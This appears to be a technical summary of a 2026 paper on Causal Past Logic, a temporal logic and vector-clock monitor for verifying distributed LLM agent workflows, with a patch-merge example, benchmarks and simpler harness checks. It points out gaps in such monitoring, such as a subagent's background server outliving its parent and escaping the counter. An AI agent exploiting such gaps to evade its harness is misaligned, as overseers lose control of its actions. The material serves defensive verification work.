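*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adds a temporal logic to ZipperGen. Agents use the logic to choose a branch or decide whether to continue a loop. The main example is deciding whether to merge a patch into a code base. One agent, the TestRunner, tests the patch, another scans it for security problems, and the Orchestrator proposes a version to merge. The Committer then has to decide using only the information that has reached it so far.

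Causal Past Logic (CPL) has "previously" and "since" (S), which look back along the lifeline of a single agent. Two further constructions look at other agents:

- @A(φ) holds if φ holds at A's latest visible event, that is, the last event of A that comes causally before the current one.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

If no event of A is visible yet, @A(φ) is false, and so is any comparison that uses @A.x. At an event of A, @A(φ) and @A.x refer to the current event.

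The Committer's condition on the tests is

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The first part requires the test result to be for the version the Orchestrator has proposed. The second part requires that the tests passed and that the status has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new version, so a pass for an old version doesn't carry over. After a pass, it can set the status to "checking" and continue testing, and the pass stays valid. The condition on the security scan has the same form.

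The difficult case is a test failure that the Committer hasn't heard about. The table below shows a simplified run, without the security scan and the messages that hand out the patch. The three numbers count the events of the TestRunner, the Orchestrator and the Committer that are visible at each point:

| Event | Visible events | Second part of the condition, at the Committer |
|---|---|---|
| TestRunner starts, status "pending" | 1, 0, 0 | |
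| TestRunner sets status "passed" | 2, 0, 0 | |
| TestRunner sends the result | 3, 0, 0 | |
| Committer receives the result | 3, 0, 1 | true |
| TestRunner sets status "failed" | 4, 0, 0 | |
| TestRunner sends an update | 5, 0, 0 | |
| Orchestrator sends the proposal | 0, 1, 0 | |
| Committer receives the proposal | 3, 1, 2 | true |
| Committer decides | 3, 1, 3 | true |
| Committer receives the update | 5, 1, 4 | false |

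When the Committer decides, the latest TestRunner event it can see is the third one, where the status was still "passed", so it merges the patch even though the tests have failed by then. A monitor that read all the events in this table's order would have blocked the merge.

The condition therefore correctly reflects what the Committer knew, but that may not be enough to keep out a bad patch. If one harness runs all the agents and records every event, it should use the complete log for this decision. CPL is useful when there is no complete log or when the log would arrive too late.

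### The monitor for Causal Past Logic

Each agent runs its own part of the monitor, which keeps a vector clock (the list of counts in the table above). For each agent, it also keeps the truth value of every subformula at that agent's latest visible event, along with the variables that the formulas read from other agents. Every message carries a copy of this information.

When an agent receives a message, it compares the message's clock with its own. Wherever the message has a higher count for another agent, the receiver copies that agent's count and stored values. It then adds one to its own count and evaluates the formulas, using the same rule for "since" as the monitors for a single trace. Messages can safely arrive out of order, because an older message never has a higher count than a newer one from the same sender and so cannot overwrite newer information.

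Bollig proves that the monitor's value for each formula is correct at every event. The main step deals with an agent receiving a message. The events of another agent C that the receiver could already see form an initial stretch of C's lifeline, and so do those that the sender could see. One stretch contains the other, so the higher of the two event counts identifies the latest event of C that is now visible. Bollig also checked the proof with the proof checker Lean, but only for an abstract version of the algorithm, so the Python implementation could still contain errors.

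He measured the monitor on a laptop processor:

| Formula | Agents | Time to process a received message | Monitor data per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete merge condition | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 2 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 128 comparisons, 128 variables | 8 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

The times don't include encoding or sending the messages. They are tiny compared with a language model call, which often takes seconds. The amount of data is more likely to become a problem, since every message carries an entry for every agent.

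Bollig also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, write workflows from short descriptions, with three runs for each of two tasks. All six final workflows gave the expected results. In one run, the model first put "since" outside the @ operator, so the formula applied to the wrong agent's history. The model found the mistake through its own tests and corrected it. The guide it had read contained no temporal operators, so in the second task the model had to find "since" elsewhere, twice in the library's built-in documentation and once through an error message that suggested the name. Six runs on two small tasks don't show how well the model would handle a complicated policy.

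CPL needs a finite set of agents that is fixed before the run, so it can't describe an LCM map that starts one subagent for each item. It also can't match a call with its return. Its "since" covers all of an agent's past events, including those inside completed calls, so the logic can't express local closing when an agent's calls nest without limit. Adding the abstract "since" of past-time CaRet looks feasible, because it only requires each agent to keep its own stack, but Bollig's proof doesn't cover that extension.

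### Counting open children

The requirement that no parent returns before its subagents needs much less machinery. If every agent has an identifier and the log names its parent, the harness can count the open children of each agent:

```
call c by p:   if p is not open, report "parent has already returned"
               set parent[c] = p and children[c] = 0
               add 1 to children[p]

return c:      if c is not open, report "no such agent"
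               if children[c] > 0, report "subagents still running"
               subtract 1 from children[parent[c]]
               remove c from the open agents
```

The outermost agent has no parent, so the program skips the lines about p for it. In the trace at the start of this section, P's count rises to 2 and is back at 0 when P returns, so the program raises no false alarm. If P returned right after event 4, its count would be 1 and the program would report it. A count is enough because the identifiers show which agent each return belongs to, so the order of the returns doesn't matter. The program handles any number of agents at any depth, and stores one number and one parent identifier for each open agent.

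The harness can also rule out the fault altogether. In structured concurrency, a program may start parallel tasks only inside a block, and the block cannot end until all of them have ended. Python has offered this since version 3.11:

```
async with asyncio.TaskGroup() as group:
    group.create_task(run_agent("A"))
    group.create_task(run_agent("B"))
# the program gets here only after A and B have both ended
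```

If one task fails with an error, the group cancels the others and waits for them to stop. LCM's Tasks tool is similar in that the parent receives the combined results as the answer to a single tool call. The block controls only its own tasks, so if a subagent starts a background server from a shell, the server can outlive the block. The counter won't include it either unless the harness logs it.

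Neither method looks at what the agents do while they run:

| Requirement | Counter | Structured concurrency | What else would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| no agent returns before its subagents | checks it | guarantees it | |
| no agent has more than ten open subagents | checks it | no | |
| only agents below an approved agent delete files | no | no | following the parent identifiers, or NTL for a proof |
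| each agent closes what it opened, in the same invocation | no | no | CaRet on each agent's own nested word |
| two agents never hold the same lock at once | no | no | one log with the events of all agents in order |
| the Committer merges only after hearing that the tests passed | no | no | CPL |

Closing in scope needs more care when agents run in parallel. When only one agent works at a time, everything that happens after an invocation takes a lock and before it returns happens in that invocation or in something it called. With parallel agents, a sibling can also act during that time. Suppose A takes a lock, and its sibling B releases it before A returns. The lock is closed in time, but by an agent that A never called, and A may still have been relying on it.

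A harness can detect this without a temporal logic. It records which agent took each lock. At every unlock, it follows the parent identifiers from the agent that unlocks, and reports a violation if it never reaches the agent that took the lock. When an agent returns, the harness reports any lock the agent took that has not been released. If agents also make nested calls, each of those calls needs an identifier too, because an agent can take a lock in one call and release it only after that call has returned.
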